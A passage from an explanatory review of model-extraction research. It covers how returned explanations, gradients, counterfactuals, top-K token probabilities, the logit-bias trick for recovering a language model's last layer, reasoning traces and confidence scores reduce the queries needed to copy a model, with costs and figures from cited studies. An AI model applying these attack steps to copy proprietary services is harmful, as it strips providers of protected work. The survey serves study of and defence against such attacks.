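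The attack failed on images. Individual pixels all had similar importance, so the explanations gave no useful direction. The attacker would have needed explanations based on larger regions. The attack also struggled with complicated trees, where the search never reached some of the rarer branches.

Another approach trains the student to reproduce the original model's explanations as well as its predictions. In *Towards Explainable Model Extraction Attacks*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2022) did this with feature-importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the answer. Oksuz and colleagues consider this one of the cleaner comparisons in their review, since the student trained without explanations had the same design. The maps raised accuracy by up to 1.25 points on MNIST, 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100. The small gains on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST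 are unsurprising, since copies of digit and clothing classifiers are usually accurate already. Without a curve of accuracy against queries, these gains can't be converted into a number of queries saved.

The experiment closest to chemistry involves graph neural networks, which take in graphs, or sets of connected points, such as atoms joined by bonds. *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (2025) describes an attack that trains the copy to rank the parts of each graph in the same order of importance as the original does, and uses the explanations to create more training graphs. On NCI109, a set of chemical compounds labelled by their activity against cancer cells, Oksuz and colleagues report that fidelity was 11.59 points higher than for an attack that used predictions alone. The gain varied with the neural network and the explanation method, and the figure combines the effects of the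 ranking and the additional graphs. Still, it suggests that highlighting the atoms behind a prediction, which a chemist would find useful, can also noticeably help someone copy the model.

### Hidden evaluations and homemade explanations

Counting calls can make explanations look more efficient than they are. To compute the exact Shapley values that SHAP is based on, a service may have to evaluate all 1,024 combinations of ten features. In practice services use approximations, but LIME and SHAP still usually run the model many times for each explanation. A copier who makes one call for an explanation therefore gets a summary of many answers. Oksuz and colleagues recommend that researchers report both the number of calls and the number of times the model runs. The number of runs per call can vary greatly between types of explanation. A raw gradient takes little more computation than a prediction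 but contains thousands of numbers.

If the provider stopped returning explanations, a copier would have to estimate the gradients itself. For a solubility service with 50 inputs that returns exact probabilities, estimating a gradient takes 51 calls, one for the compound itself and one for a small change in each input. Rounding makes this harder but not impossible. If the probability rises by 0.042 for each unit of the first input, a change of 0.1 units moves it by only 0.004, which usually disappears when the service rounds to two decimals. A change of one unit moves it by about 0.04, which remains visible. Neither change usually alters the predicted label, so estimating gradients takes many more calls if the provider withholds the probabilities as well.

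For images, changing one pixel at a time takes too many queries. *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (2024) describes an attack that divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels, and changes a whole patch at a time. The number of queries then depends on the number of patches. These larger changes also look less like the pixel-level alterations that some defences try to detect. Because the resulting estimates vary widely, the attack filters out extreme values before using them.

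Oksuz and colleagues report that, in later work by Yan and colleagues, explanations the copier derived itself provided part of the advantage of explanations returned by the service. There are two possible reasons. If the copier makes extra queries to derive an explanation, those queries supply new information and should count toward the query budget. If the copier computes the explanation from answers it already has, the explanation reveals nothing more about the original model, and any improvement comes from a better training method. A provider could not prevent that improvement by withholding explanations.

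### Uncertainty estimates and causal explanations

None of the 13 extraction studies tests a returned uncertainty estimate or causal explanation, and no other published experiment appears to isolate the effect of either. The closest evidence on uncertainty is Krishna and colleagues' experiment with five versions of one model. The service did not return the disagreement between the versions, so the result does not show how many queries that information would save.

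Counterfactuals are the closest tested substitute for causal explanations, but they describe the model rather than the causes of the property it predicts. A service that predicts whether a compound is soluble might report that its answer would change from "no" to "yes" if the compound's melting point were 20 °C lower. This helps someone copying the model locate its decision boundary, even if no such compound exists. A causal explanation would describe why melting point affects solubility, which could help the copier predict the answers for other compounds but might not reveal where this model's boundary lies. Experiments on written reasoning, another form of explanation, have used language models.

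Oksuz and colleagues propose a benchmark that would put the same model behind several interfaces, each returning a different output, such as labels, scores, feature importance or counterfactuals, and give the copier the same knowledge each time. Adding an uncertainty decomposition and a causal explanation would supply the missing measurements. To separate their effects, each would have to come with the same probability, since most of the advantage of an interface that returns a probability and an explanation could come from the probability.

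### The largest savings

| Explanation | Result with it | Comparison without it | Was the rest of the attack the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradients, CIFAR-10 (*MEGEX*, 2024 version) | 81.13% accuracy, 2.5 million queries | 81.13% accuracy, 20 million queries | Nearly |
| Counterfactuals, Adult (Aïvodji and colleagues) | About 93% fidelity, 1,000 queries | 81.3% fidelity, 8,059 queries | No; the label-only student trained poorly |
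| SHAP to choose queries, Adult tree (AUTOLYCUS) | 93.7% fidelity, 1,000 queries | Exact copy, 18,323 queries | No |
| Feature-importance maps, CIFAR-10 (Yan and colleagues) | Up to 9.25 points more accuracy | Predictions only | Yes |
| Feature importance, chemical graphs (*How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic*) | 11.59 points more fidelity | Predictions only | Partly; it also created training graphs |

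Raw gradients have the best experimental support for saving queries, cutting the number needed by a factor of eight in MEGEX and by a factor of 10 to 1,000 in Milli and colleagues' tests. These savings require gradients that the service has not processed much and, for MEGEX, a separate gradient for each class. They tend to be smaller for larger networks. Counterfactuals could save even more when the model is linear or a tree and the service returns the exact nearest point, but the evidence for this comes mainly from proofs. For neural networks on tabular data, counterfactuals clearly help a copier who can make only a few hundred queries and knows roughly what real inputs look like. No experiment has compared them with a label-only attack that searches for the boundary, so it is unknown how many label queries each counterfactual replaces.

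## Experiments on language models: token probabilities, text and reasoning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries, and then usually samples one according to these probabilities. A provider can return the text alone, the text with some of the probabilities, or the text with the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. Each token in the text is one sample from the model's probabilities, so a long reply contains hundreds of samples.

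APIs that return token probabilities usually return at most about 20 per position. If the solubility service ran on a language model and the user asked for a one-word reply, the list might begin with "Yes" at 0.66, "No" at 0.27 and "yes" at 0.04. Adding the probabilities of "Yes" and "yes" gives 0.70, the probability that the model writes yes. This matches how often such compounds dissolve only if the model is calibrated.

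### Recovering the last layer

In 2024, two groups of researchers used short lists of this kind to study the internals of commercial models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*). Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta estimated the width of a third OpenAI model (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*).

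The width, or hidden size, is the number of values in the model's internal summary of the text so far. Call it h, and call the summary g. The last layer is a matrix W with a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each value in g, and it produces the logits:

logits = W · g.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden size h of 4,096, the model builds 100,000 logits from only 4,096 numbers. Once a copier has 4,096 independent lists of logits, the list for any other prompt is a weighted sum of them. The copier can therefore find h by collecting lists until the number of independent ones stops rising. Singular value decomposition does this count on data with rounding errors, and it also yields the last layer's weight matrix W up to an unknown h-by-h matrix. The outputs alone cannot determine that unknown matrix, because the rest of the network could compensate for any choice of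 it. This low rank comes from the shape of the last layer, whereas the low logit rank in the theorems of Golowich and colleagues is a property of whole passages.

The APIs of the time returned only the top five log-probabilities, but they also let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, a feature meant for steering the text. A copier could add a large bias B to four unlikely tokens, which pushed them into the top five beside the token that was already the likeliest. For each of the four,

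original logit difference = (log-probability of the boosted token) − (log-probability of the likeliest token) − B.

If B is 30 and the API returns log probabilities of −0.2 for the boosted token and −24.2 for the favourite, the original difference was 24 − 30 = −6, so the boosted token was about 400 times less likely than the favourite. Repeating this with other groups of four tokens recovers the whole list. If the API returns only text, the copier can raise a token's bias until that token replaces the favourite. The bias required equals the difference between their logits.

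Carlini and colleagues measured how many API calls each version took. Their measurements are one of the few direct comparisons between types of answer on a large language model.

| What the API returns | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top log-probability only | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Text only | 3.7 | 18.0 |

For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering one full list of token probabilities takes 25,000 calls if the API returns the top five probabilities and 370,000 if it returns only text. Returning probabilities cut the number of calls by a factor of about 15, provided the attacker could also set the logit bias.

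Extracting the last layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, which have hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048, cost $4 and $12. Finding the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct cost $200. The researchers estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost $2,000, but did not do so. OpenAI confirmed that the size was correct and asked them not to publish it. Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 full lists of token probabilities from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The number of linearly independent lists stopped rising between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true hidden size was 4,096, since designers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted answers would have inflated the count. They put the cost at less than $1,000.

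One layer is a small part of a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second. Knowing the width does not improve a competitor's model either. The more practical gain is that later queries need fewer calls. Once a copier has found the space that contains all the lists, about 4,096 logits determine the rest of any new list. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that a full list then takes about 800 calls instead of 20,000, which would help anyone training a student on full probabilities.

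OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. OpenAI had already stopped returning probabilities for text that the user supplies, as opposed to text that the model generates. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full lists of probabilities from an API that lacks the bias setting.

Some providers have since stopped returning probabilities. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) lists no probabilities for OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, the top five for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and the top 20 for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

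### What a top-20 list leaves open

Without the bias setting, a copier sees probabilities for only the most likely tokens. If the model has a hidden size of 4,096, even someone who knew its last layer would need roughly 4,096 probabilities to work out the full list, but would get only 20. Nie and colleagues calculate how much uncertainty remains after the copier sees the 20 returned probabilities.

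A service might be asked which of six solvents works best and return scores for only the top two. If the scores imply that the first solvent is 2.5 times as likely as the second, the two can be given weights of 5 and 2. Each of the four hidden solvents has a weight of at most 2, since otherwise it would have been in the top two. Their combined weight is therefore between 0 and 8, so their share of the total probability could be anywhere from 0 to 8/15, or 53 per cent.

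In general, a vocabulary has V tokens and the API shows K of them. Let Z be the sum of e^(logit) over the visible tokens and τ the lowest visible logit. Each hidden token has a weight of at most e^τ, so the largest possible hidden share is

U = (V − K)e^τ / (Z + (V − K)e^τ).

U is also the greatest total variation distance between any two distributions that fit the list. One extreme distribution gives the hidden tokens no probability, and the other gives them a total of U and multiplies every visible probability by 1 − U. The two differ by U in total on the visible tokens and by U on the hidden ones, so their total variation distance, which is half the sum of these differences, is U. Two distributions that both give weight to hidden tokens can't be further apart than this. A copier can compute U, and so knows how much is missing, from a single answer.

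In a language model, U is large because there are so many hidden tokens, even though each can have only a tiny probability. On a model with a vocabulary of 151,936, Nie and colleagues found an average U of 0.908 at K = 20 and still 0.809 at K = 100.

This calculation assumes that the API returns relative scores. If it returns probabilities normalized over the whole vocabulary, the copier can subtract their sum from 1 to find the hidden share, which is the total probability of the tokens not returned. With solvents at 0.5 and 0.2, the hidden share is 0.3, and only its division among the other four is unknown. The largest distance between compatible distributions then falls to the hidden share, as long as there are enough hidden tokens to divide it in two entirely different ways. At K = 20, that distance averaged 0.176 on the same model. APIs that return log-probabilities usually normalize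 them, so the smaller number applies to most services.

A copier who knows which public model the provider started from can narrow the range further. If fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) raised no hidden logit by more than 1, U falls from 0.908 to 0.492. That assumption was too optimistic for the model Nie and colleagues tested, where even a limit of 5, which gives a U of 0.752, failed at 21 per cent of positions.

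### Copying a teacher of grade-school mathematics

Nie and colleagues then tested whether filling in the probabilities would give the copier the teacher's abilities. They took Qwen3-0.6B, a public model with 0.6 billion parameters, and trained it on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with worked solutions. Its score on 500 test problems rose from 4.0 to 44.6 per cent. That gain of 40.6 points is what a copier would want. The students started from the same public model, and the researchers measured the share of the gain that each one acquired:

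(student's score − 4.0) / 40.6.

They repeated the exercise with Python programming problems, on which training had raised the teacher from 2 to 29 per cent.

| What the student learned from | Mathematics score | Share of the gain, mathematics | Share of the gain, programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K probabilities | 8.8% | 12% | 46% |
| Full probabilities | 26.9% | 56% | 44% |
| Written solutions | 43.0% | 96% | 100% |

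For mathematics, there were only 2,000 written solutions, and they came without probabilities. Under the ranking that Jagielski and colleagues used for classifiers, text should have been the least useful of the three kinds of answer.

The positions each student was trained on explain this result. The students in the top two rows learned from the teacher's probabilities on the problem text. For a problem about three boxes of 12 pens at $2 a pen, the teacher's solution might be "3 × 12 = 36 pens, and 36 × 2 = 72 dollars". At the end of the question, the teacher's probabilities cover only the next token, so they might show that the solution probably begins with "3", but they contain nothing about the multiplications that come later. The written solution shows every step for the student to imitate.

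The experiment therefore compares precise answers about the question with sampled answers along the solution, more than it compares probabilities with text. At 100 tokens each, 2,000 solutions would provide 200,000 sampled answers, all at positions where the teacher was doing arithmetic. The formula of Menon and colleagues for random inputs favours exchanging precise answers for many sampled ones in this way. No student in this experiment received the teacher's probabilities at every step of its solutions. A student trained on the solutions and on probabilities from other text scored 45.7 per cent, slightly more than the teacher, but the difference from 43.0 was small enough to be chance.

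Full probabilities on the questions transferred a surprisingly high 56 per cent, probably in large part because teacher and student began with identical parameters. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities on the questions may therefore also move it towards solving them as the teacher does. A copier who started from a different public model might gain much less. Nie and colleagues ran a small test with different starting models, a teacher of 1.7 billion parameters and a student of 0.6 billion, but measured only how closely the probabilities matched. Top-K outputs gave no improvement over training without a teacher, and full probabilities gave a small one.

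Students trained on Wikipedia text also showed that matching the teacher's probabilities more closely did not guarantee acquiring more of its abilities. With full probabilities, a student closed 97 per cent of the gap to the teacher's distribution, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between distributions), yet acquired only 15 per cent of the mathematical gain. One top-K student ended up further from the teacher's distribution than a student with no teacher, but acquired 28 per cent of the gain. Nie and colleagues found that this kind of training preserved the teacher's most likely token more often while distorting the probabilities of unlikely ones. Preserving the top token may matter more for getting sums right. Since the 28 per cent gained from unrelated text exceeds the 12 per cent gained from the actual problems, the lower figure is not the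 most that students can learn from top-K outputs, and may reflect the training method as much as the outputs themselves.

In programming, the top-K and full-probability students were too close to separate because results varied by five to eight points between runs. Nie and colleagues conclude that the value of each output depends on how a model carries out the task. Their measurements of transferred ability cover one small model family, with teacher and student of the same size, but wider practice is consistent with their results. As they note, DeepSeek's R1 project showed in 2025 that students could acquire reasoning ability by training on written solutions, without access to logits.

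### Scoring what the student writes

A student model trained on a teacher's finished solutions learns to continue text that the teacher wrote, but when it works alone it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. A multiplication error in the second line, for example, puts it in a situation that no training example covered.

On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write first. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, described the method in a 2025 article, building on earlier academic work. The student attempts a problem, and the teacher reads the attempt and computes the probability that it would have given to each token the student chose. Training then reduces the sum, over all tokens in the attempt, of

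ln(student's probability) − ln(teacher's probability).

If the student writes "3 × 12 = 38" and assigns "38" a probability of 0.2, while the teacher assigns it 0.001, that token contributes ln(0.2/0.001), or about 5.3. A token to which both assign the same probability contributes nothing. The student thus gets feedback on where it went wrong, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problem might indicate only that the final answer was incorrect.

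The developers of Qwen3 tested this on a student with eight billion parameters. After training on the teacher's text, the student scored 55.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 74.4 per cent. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached 67.6 per cent and took about ten times as much computing time. The 19-point improvement came from adding token scores after training on text, so it does not show that scores can replace text.

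In both this experiment and Nie and colleagues', the successful student received information throughout the solution, although the results seem opposite. Probabilities are very useful when they also cover the whole solution. On-policy distillation needs only one number per token rather than full probabilities.

On-policy distillation uses the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote, which few commercial APIs provide. OpenAI used to return probabilities for supplied text but has stopped. An API that returns the 20 most likely tokens and can continue a partly written reply could provide some of these probabilities, but only for one position at a time, and only when the student's token is among the 20. Scoring a 1,000-token attempt would then take up to 1,000 calls instead of one. Developers distilling their own models don't face this restriction, so published results on on-policy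 distillation mostly describe what a model's owner can do.

Text-only methods can recover part of the benefit. Microsoft Research's generative adversarial distillation (2025) trains a third network to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's, and rewards the student for answers that this network misclassifies as the teacher's. The teacher supplies only text. A copier can also ask the teacher to grade or correct an attempt in words. A grade is much less detailed than a thousand token scores, but any API that returns text can supply one.

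If a method requires the teacher to grade new attempts, the copier has to keep querying, because the student's attempts change as it learns and earlier scores become less relevant. Such a method can therefore need more calls than one that uses a fixed collection of solutions, even if it takes little compute. Adversarial distillation avoids this because it can reuse the same teacher answers throughout training.

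### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning serves the user as an explanation, by far the most detailed kind that extraction research has tested. A student model has to work backwards from a gradient or a counterfactual to the model that produced it, but it can learn to carry out the steps in written reasoning because they are part of how the original model reaches its answer.

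A chain of reasoning can train a student well even if it does not faithfully describe how the teacher reached its answer, as long as following the steps tends to lead to the right answer. A chain that leaves out the real reason for an answer would still mislead a user trying to understand the model.

Providers now treat these reasoning chains as the part of the output most worth protecting. Google at first showed users Gemini's reasoning and then hid it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says Google probably did so for fear of distillation. Other services show a summary. This creates a natural experiment on how much the detail of an explanation matters for extraction, because the answer itself is unchanged.

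Anthropic compared training a student model on another model's complete reasoning with training it on summaries of that reasoning, in connection with *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). According to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report, a student trained on the complete reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in open-source software, while a student trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent. Replacing the full text with summaries therefore raised the failure rate from 19.6 to 28.2 per cent, an increase of more than two-fifths.

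Training on summaries still produced a capable student. How much of the benefit of training on full reasoning they preserved depends on how well the student would have scored without any of this training. If it would have scored 60 per cent, summaries provided 11.8 of the 20.4 points gained from full reasoning, or 58 per cent of the benefit. If it would have scored 70 per cent, they provided only 17 per cent of the benefit. The comparison is also only between full reasoning and summaries, so measuring what an explanation adds would require a student trained on finished code with no reasoning.

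OpenAI reached a similar result on programming and defensive computer security. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, reports that students given exact reasoning did better than students given high-level summaries, and that the advantage remained after a small amount of reinforcement learning. Both companies sell access to these models and have an interest in showing that hiding the reasoning works, but there is little reason to doubt the direction of the effect.

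The advantage of full reasoning may shrink with further training. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that after more reinforcement learning, approximate reasoning can improve a student as much as full reasoning does. In experiments by Anshumann and colleagues, the advantage of probabilities also faded with long training. An early advantage could still decide whether a copy is worth making if the copier has few training problems or little computing power.

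### One probability or a long derivation

The solubility service answers at a single position, so the number 0.70 gives the copier the complete answer, with no later steps to miss. Top-K censoring hides much of the distribution over a vocabulary of 150,000, but it hides nothing when the only possible answers are yes and no. The poor results from probabilities in the mathematics experiment should therefore not carry over. Nie and colleagues' students had to produce a chain of arithmetic after seeing only how the teacher processed the question, whereas a student of solubility has to produce the same kind of number it was trained on.

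This holds if the number follows fairly directly from the input. Existing solubility models compute it in one pass from a description of the molecule, and a student can learn to do the same from enough examples. A predictor that used a long calculation would be harder to copy from its probabilities alone. For example, to predict whether a ten-step synthesis will give a good yield, it might estimate each step's chance of success and multiply the estimates. If each step had a 0.9 chance of success and the steps were independent, it would return 0.35. The student would have to work out from many such answers that there were ten steps and what determined each one, whereas a written derivation would list them. Derivations should save the most queries for questions of this kind, and very few for questions that a familiar model can already answer in one pass.

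The Predictor and Explainer that Bengio and colleagues propose could return an explanation trace with a probability for each statement, which would give a copier both the reasoning steps and a precise judgement of each one. That is closer to on-policy distillation than to either of the outputs in Nie and colleagues' main comparison. The resemblance is stronger still because the Predictor accepts any statement the user submits, so a student model could write its own derivation and have each line checked, at one call per line. This is the ordinary way to query the Predictor, whereas restricted language-model APIs no longer offer copiers anything as convenient.

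In on-policy distillation, however, the teacher's score is the probability that it would have written the token, so the student learns to write as the teacher does. The Predictor instead gives the probability that a statement is true. A student trained on these scores would learn which lines of its own reasoning to trust, and might arrive at the Predictor's probabilities in a different way. Training would also have to reward useful lines separately, since a derivation made up of obvious truths would score very well.

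## Evidence from copying and compressing scientific models

Scientists routinely train a new model (the student) on the predictions of an existing one (the teacher), usually to get a faster model or to make up for a shortage of measurements. These projects are the closest available evidence on copying a scientific predictor, but their developers had advantages that someone copying a restricted service would lack. They could download the teacher or its predictions, so nobody limited their queries or rounded the answers. They also had laboratory measurements or physics calculations to train on. Most of them wanted the student to be accurate rather than to match the teacher, and counted it as a success when the student corrected the teacher's errors. Their results therefore show what a student can learn from a scientific teacher, but not how well a provider could prevent copying.

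### Confidence scores for protein structures

AlphaFold, developed by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. It also estimates how accurate each small part of the prediction is, using a score called pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test). The underlying test compares a prediction with the true structure and counts how many distances between neighbouring atoms are correct, within set tolerances. AlphaFold estimates the result without seeing the true structure. Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, explains that in AlphaFold 3 a separate part of the network makes this estimate, after training to predict how far the model's structures differ from experimental ones. The score runs from 0 to 100, or from 0 to 1 in some papers.

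The pTM score estimates the accuracy of the whole structure, as measured by the TM-score:

TM = (1/L) Σ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²).

L is the number of amino acids, and dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and true positions of amino acid i once the two structures are overlaid. The scale d₀ grows with the length of the protein. For 100 amino acids it is about 3.7 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), so an amino acid that far out of place counts half as much as a perfectly placed one. If AlphaFold predicts two halves of a protein well but assigns low confidence to how they fit together, pLDDT can be high while pTM is low. A related score, ipTM, covers the fit between separate molecules.

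### How a student benefits from the scores

Three recent models learned largely from predicted structures, and their developers used confidence scores to select them.

| Model | Experimental structures | Predicted structures | Confidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeedFold | 180,540 | 3.3 million from a public database | pLDDT of at least 0.8 |
| | | 23.1 million newly generated | No stated cut-off |
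| SimpleFold, largest version | About 160,000 | About 270,000 from a curated collection | Average pLDDT above 85, with little variation |
| | | Up to 8.6 million others | Average pLDDT above 80 |
| TerraBind | 167,588 | 542,378 single proteins | pTM above 0.9 |
| | | 438,957 proteins with a bound molecule | ipTM above 0.9 |

Confidence scores help because they let a copier filter out likely errors, and a student model cannot average away its teacher's systematic errors. Suppose 700 of 1,000 predicted structures are accurate, and the copier keeps the 600 with the highest scores, of which 570 are accurate. The share of misleading examples falls from 30 per cent to 5 per cent, but the copier also loses 130 accurate structures. The scores do not have to be calibrated. If they overstated every structure's accuracy by ten points, the top 600 would be the same. Filtering suits only a copier who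 wants accuracy, because it discards many of the mistakes that a high-fidelity copy has to reproduce.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SeedFold*, assembled 26.5 million training structures, 147 times as many as they had from experiments. Nearly all the non-experimental structures came from AlphaFold 2. The team took some from a public database and generated 23.1 million more with AlphaFold 2's official parameters. They drew half of their training examples from the experimental set, so each experimental structure appeared, on average, about 150 times as often as each of the 23.1 million they generated. When they removed the predicted structures partway through training, accuracy on single proteins fell immediately, while accuracy on how molecules fit together changed less, at least in the short term.

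SeedFold's training used fewer than half of those 23.1 million structures. It ran for 100,000 steps of 256 examples each and took 42 per cent of the examples from this set, or about 10.8 million draws. Even that would be far too many for an ordinary user of a restricted service. An account limited to 30 predictions a day would need almost 1,000 years to request them.

In *SimpleFold*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 700 million parameters on experimental structures alone, then on three progressively larger mixtures of experimental and predicted structures. Accuracy tended to rise with each addition. The largest version of SimpleFold, with three billion parameters, came close to AlphaFold 2 on CAMEO22, a standard set of test proteins, with an average TM-score of 0.837 compared with 0.863. It was further behind on the harder CASP14 set, where the scores were 0.720 and 0.845.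 Part of the difference may arise because AlphaFold 2 compares each protein with related sequences and SimpleFold does not.

Neither experiment compares filtered with unfiltered predictions, so both measure the value of the predicted structures, not of the confidence scores. SimpleFold improved when its developers added millions of structures with a slightly lower cut-off, which suggests that quantity can matter more than a very strict filter. However, they returned to the more reliable sets for the last part of training. In *TerraBind*, Rossi, Pederson and colleagues (2026) similarly finished training on experimental structures only, which a copier with no experimental data could not do.

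A low pLDDT score can mean that AlphaFold cannot predict a region's structure reliably, or that the region has no fixed structure. Many proteins contain these disordered regions, which constantly change shape. AlphaFold 3 at first tended to wrongly predict compact structures for them. Rathkopf recounts that its developers greatly reduced this error by training it on predictions from an earlier model, AlphaFold-Multimer, which represents disordered regions as long, loose loops. A copier who filtered strictly by pLDDT would discard many such predictions, and the copy might make the same error. If a service reported aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately, the copier could keep the disordered regions and discard only the predictions with high epistemic uncertainty.

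A confidence score is also useful only for the quantity it describes. TerraBind predicts both how a drug-like molecule sits in a protein and how strongly it binds. Rossi and colleagues point out that confidence in the position can be high even when the predicted strength is very uncertain, so they built a separate uncertainty estimate for binding strength. A copier who filtered binding-strength predictions by ipTM, which measures confidence in the position, could keep many wrong ones.

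### Genomic models that learn an ensemble's uncertainty

DEGU, a method from Peter Koo's group at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, uses uncertainty as a training target instead of a filter. It trains models that predict the results of genomic experiments from DNA sequences, such as how strongly a stretch of DNA activates a gene. In *Uncertainty-aware genomic deep learning with knowledge distillation*, Zhou, Rizzo and colleagues (2026) trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They then trained a single student to predict the average of the ten predictions for each sequence and their standard deviation, which represents epistemic uncertainty. If a laboratory had run the experiment at least three times, the student could also be trained to predict the variation between runs, as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

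Student networks trained on a quarter of the fly DNA data were about as accurate as ordinary networks trained on all 402,296 sequences, so the method replaced roughly 300,000 measurements. The gains were smaller on some other datasets, including one from human liver cells.

This comparison does not show whether the uncertainty targets made the students more accurate, because the students learned from the ensemble's average as well as its spread, while ordinary networks learned from single noisy measurements. The average probably accounts for much of the gain, since averaging ten networks cancels many of their individual errors, and the ensemble was usually more accurate than its students.

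Training on the uncertainty targets did teach the students to estimate disagreement among the ten networks, and on new sequences the spread they predicted correlated strongly with the real disagreement. But this spread was a poor guide to experimental error. Intervals meant to contain 95 per cent of measurements contained far fewer, because disagreement between networks does not reflect laboratory noise. Zhou and colleagues corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, which adjusts their width using measurements held back from training. A copier who wanted reliable intervals would also need some real measurements.

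The students also had the same architecture as their teachers. Copying uncertainty into a smaller model is harder. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* that uncertainty is difficult to preserve with existing methods, partly because smaller networks tend to vary less.

Zhou and colleagues mutated or shuffled DNA sequences during training and had the ensemble label the results. The students' predictions moved closer to the ensemble's, particularly on unusual sequences, and their accuracy on real sequences improved slightly. Any string of A, C, G and T of the right length is a valid input to these models, so a copier can easily generate more, whereas someone copying a solubility service has to find or design plausible molecules.

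Researchers can compute a map of how much each DNA letter contributes to a model's prediction. The students' maps were closer to the ensemble's average map than ordinary networks' maps were, although the students were trained only on the ensemble's predictions and their spread. A provider that withholds explanations therefore cannot prevent someone who copies the model from computing similar ones from the copy.

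### Forces and Hessians in atomic simulation

The closest scientific parallel to gradient explanations comes from machine-learning force fields. These models take the positions of a group of atoms and predict their energy, U, and the force on each atom, which simulation programs use to move the atoms step by step. The forces are the negative first derivative of the energy:

F = −∂U/∂r,

where r lists three coordinates for each atom. The Hessian is the second derivative of the energy, which describes how the forces change as the atoms move:

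H = ∂²U/∂r² = −∂F/∂r.

For a spring with energy ½kx², the force is −kx and the Hessian is k, the stiffness. A molecule of 20 atoms has one energy, 60 force values and a Hessian of 60 by 60 numbers. With the Hessian, a student can also learn the approximate forces after any small movement δ:

F(r + δ) ≈ F(r) − Hδ.

The forces that these models routinely return are gradient explanations, and Hessians contain the derivatives of those forces. In *Towards Fast, Specialized Machine Learning Force Fields*, Amin, Raja and Krishnapriyan (2025) used Hessians to train small students from large, general force fields. The table gives the average error in the students' forces, in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström. GemNet-dT and PaiNN are two student architectures.

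| Molecules and student | No teacher | Teacher's forces | Teacher's Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small molecules, GemNet-dT | 11.3 | 14.2 | 6.3 |
| Small molecules, PaiNN | 25.0 | 25.0 | 8.8 |
| Molecules with iodine, GemNet-dT | 23.4 | 26.1 | 14.7 |
| Molecules with iodine, PaiNN | 51.2 | 51.7 | 23.7 |

Hessians reduced the error by 37 to 65 per cent compared with training without a teacher. However, the table overstates how much more useful Hessians are than forces. Students in the "Hessians" column learned the teacher's Hessians as well as the true forces, which came from quantum-mechanical calculations, while those in the "forces" column learned the teacher's forces instead of the true ones.

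The "forces" column is more encouraging for a copier without quantum-mechanical calculations. Replacing the true forces with the teacher's raised the error by at most about a quarter, and sometimes hardly at all. But these students still had the true energies. A copier would have to train a student on the teacher's energies, forces and Hessians alone, and Amin and colleagues did not train any student this way.

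Hessians helped even when the teacher was inaccurate. On materials containing yttrium, the teacher's error was 45.2, while a GemNet-dT student had an error of 32.5 without the teacher and 21.3 with the teacher's Hessians. Hessians also transferred well between architectures, unlike the image gradients that Milli and colleagues tested. Exceptions included one large molecular complex, for which Hessians raised the error of a student with a third architecture, eSCN, from 8.4 to 9.9.

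As with gradients, a copier could estimate Hessians from simpler answers by making small changes to the input. For a molecule of 20 atoms, the full Hessian would take the following number of calls.

| What the service returns | Calls for one full Hessian |
|---|---|
| The Hessian | 1 |
| Energy and forces | 61 |
| Energy only | 1,891 |

If the API returns forces, the copier can estimate the Hessian by finite differences, using one call for the original positions and one for each of the 60 coordinates. If it returns only energies, the copier also has to change the coordinates in pairs. Both counts assume unrounded answers. Amin and colleagues tested finite differences for computing Hessians during training, and the final error in the forces was nearly the same as with exact derivatives.

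The real saving may be well below a factor of 61. Amin and colleagues found that a student model could learn from one randomly chosen row of the Hessian at each training step, with no clear loss of accuracy. A copier who receives forces can estimate a row with two calls. But the rows changed during training, so the experiment does not show how few rows per molecule would be enough.

### Matching AlphaFold 3 without its answers

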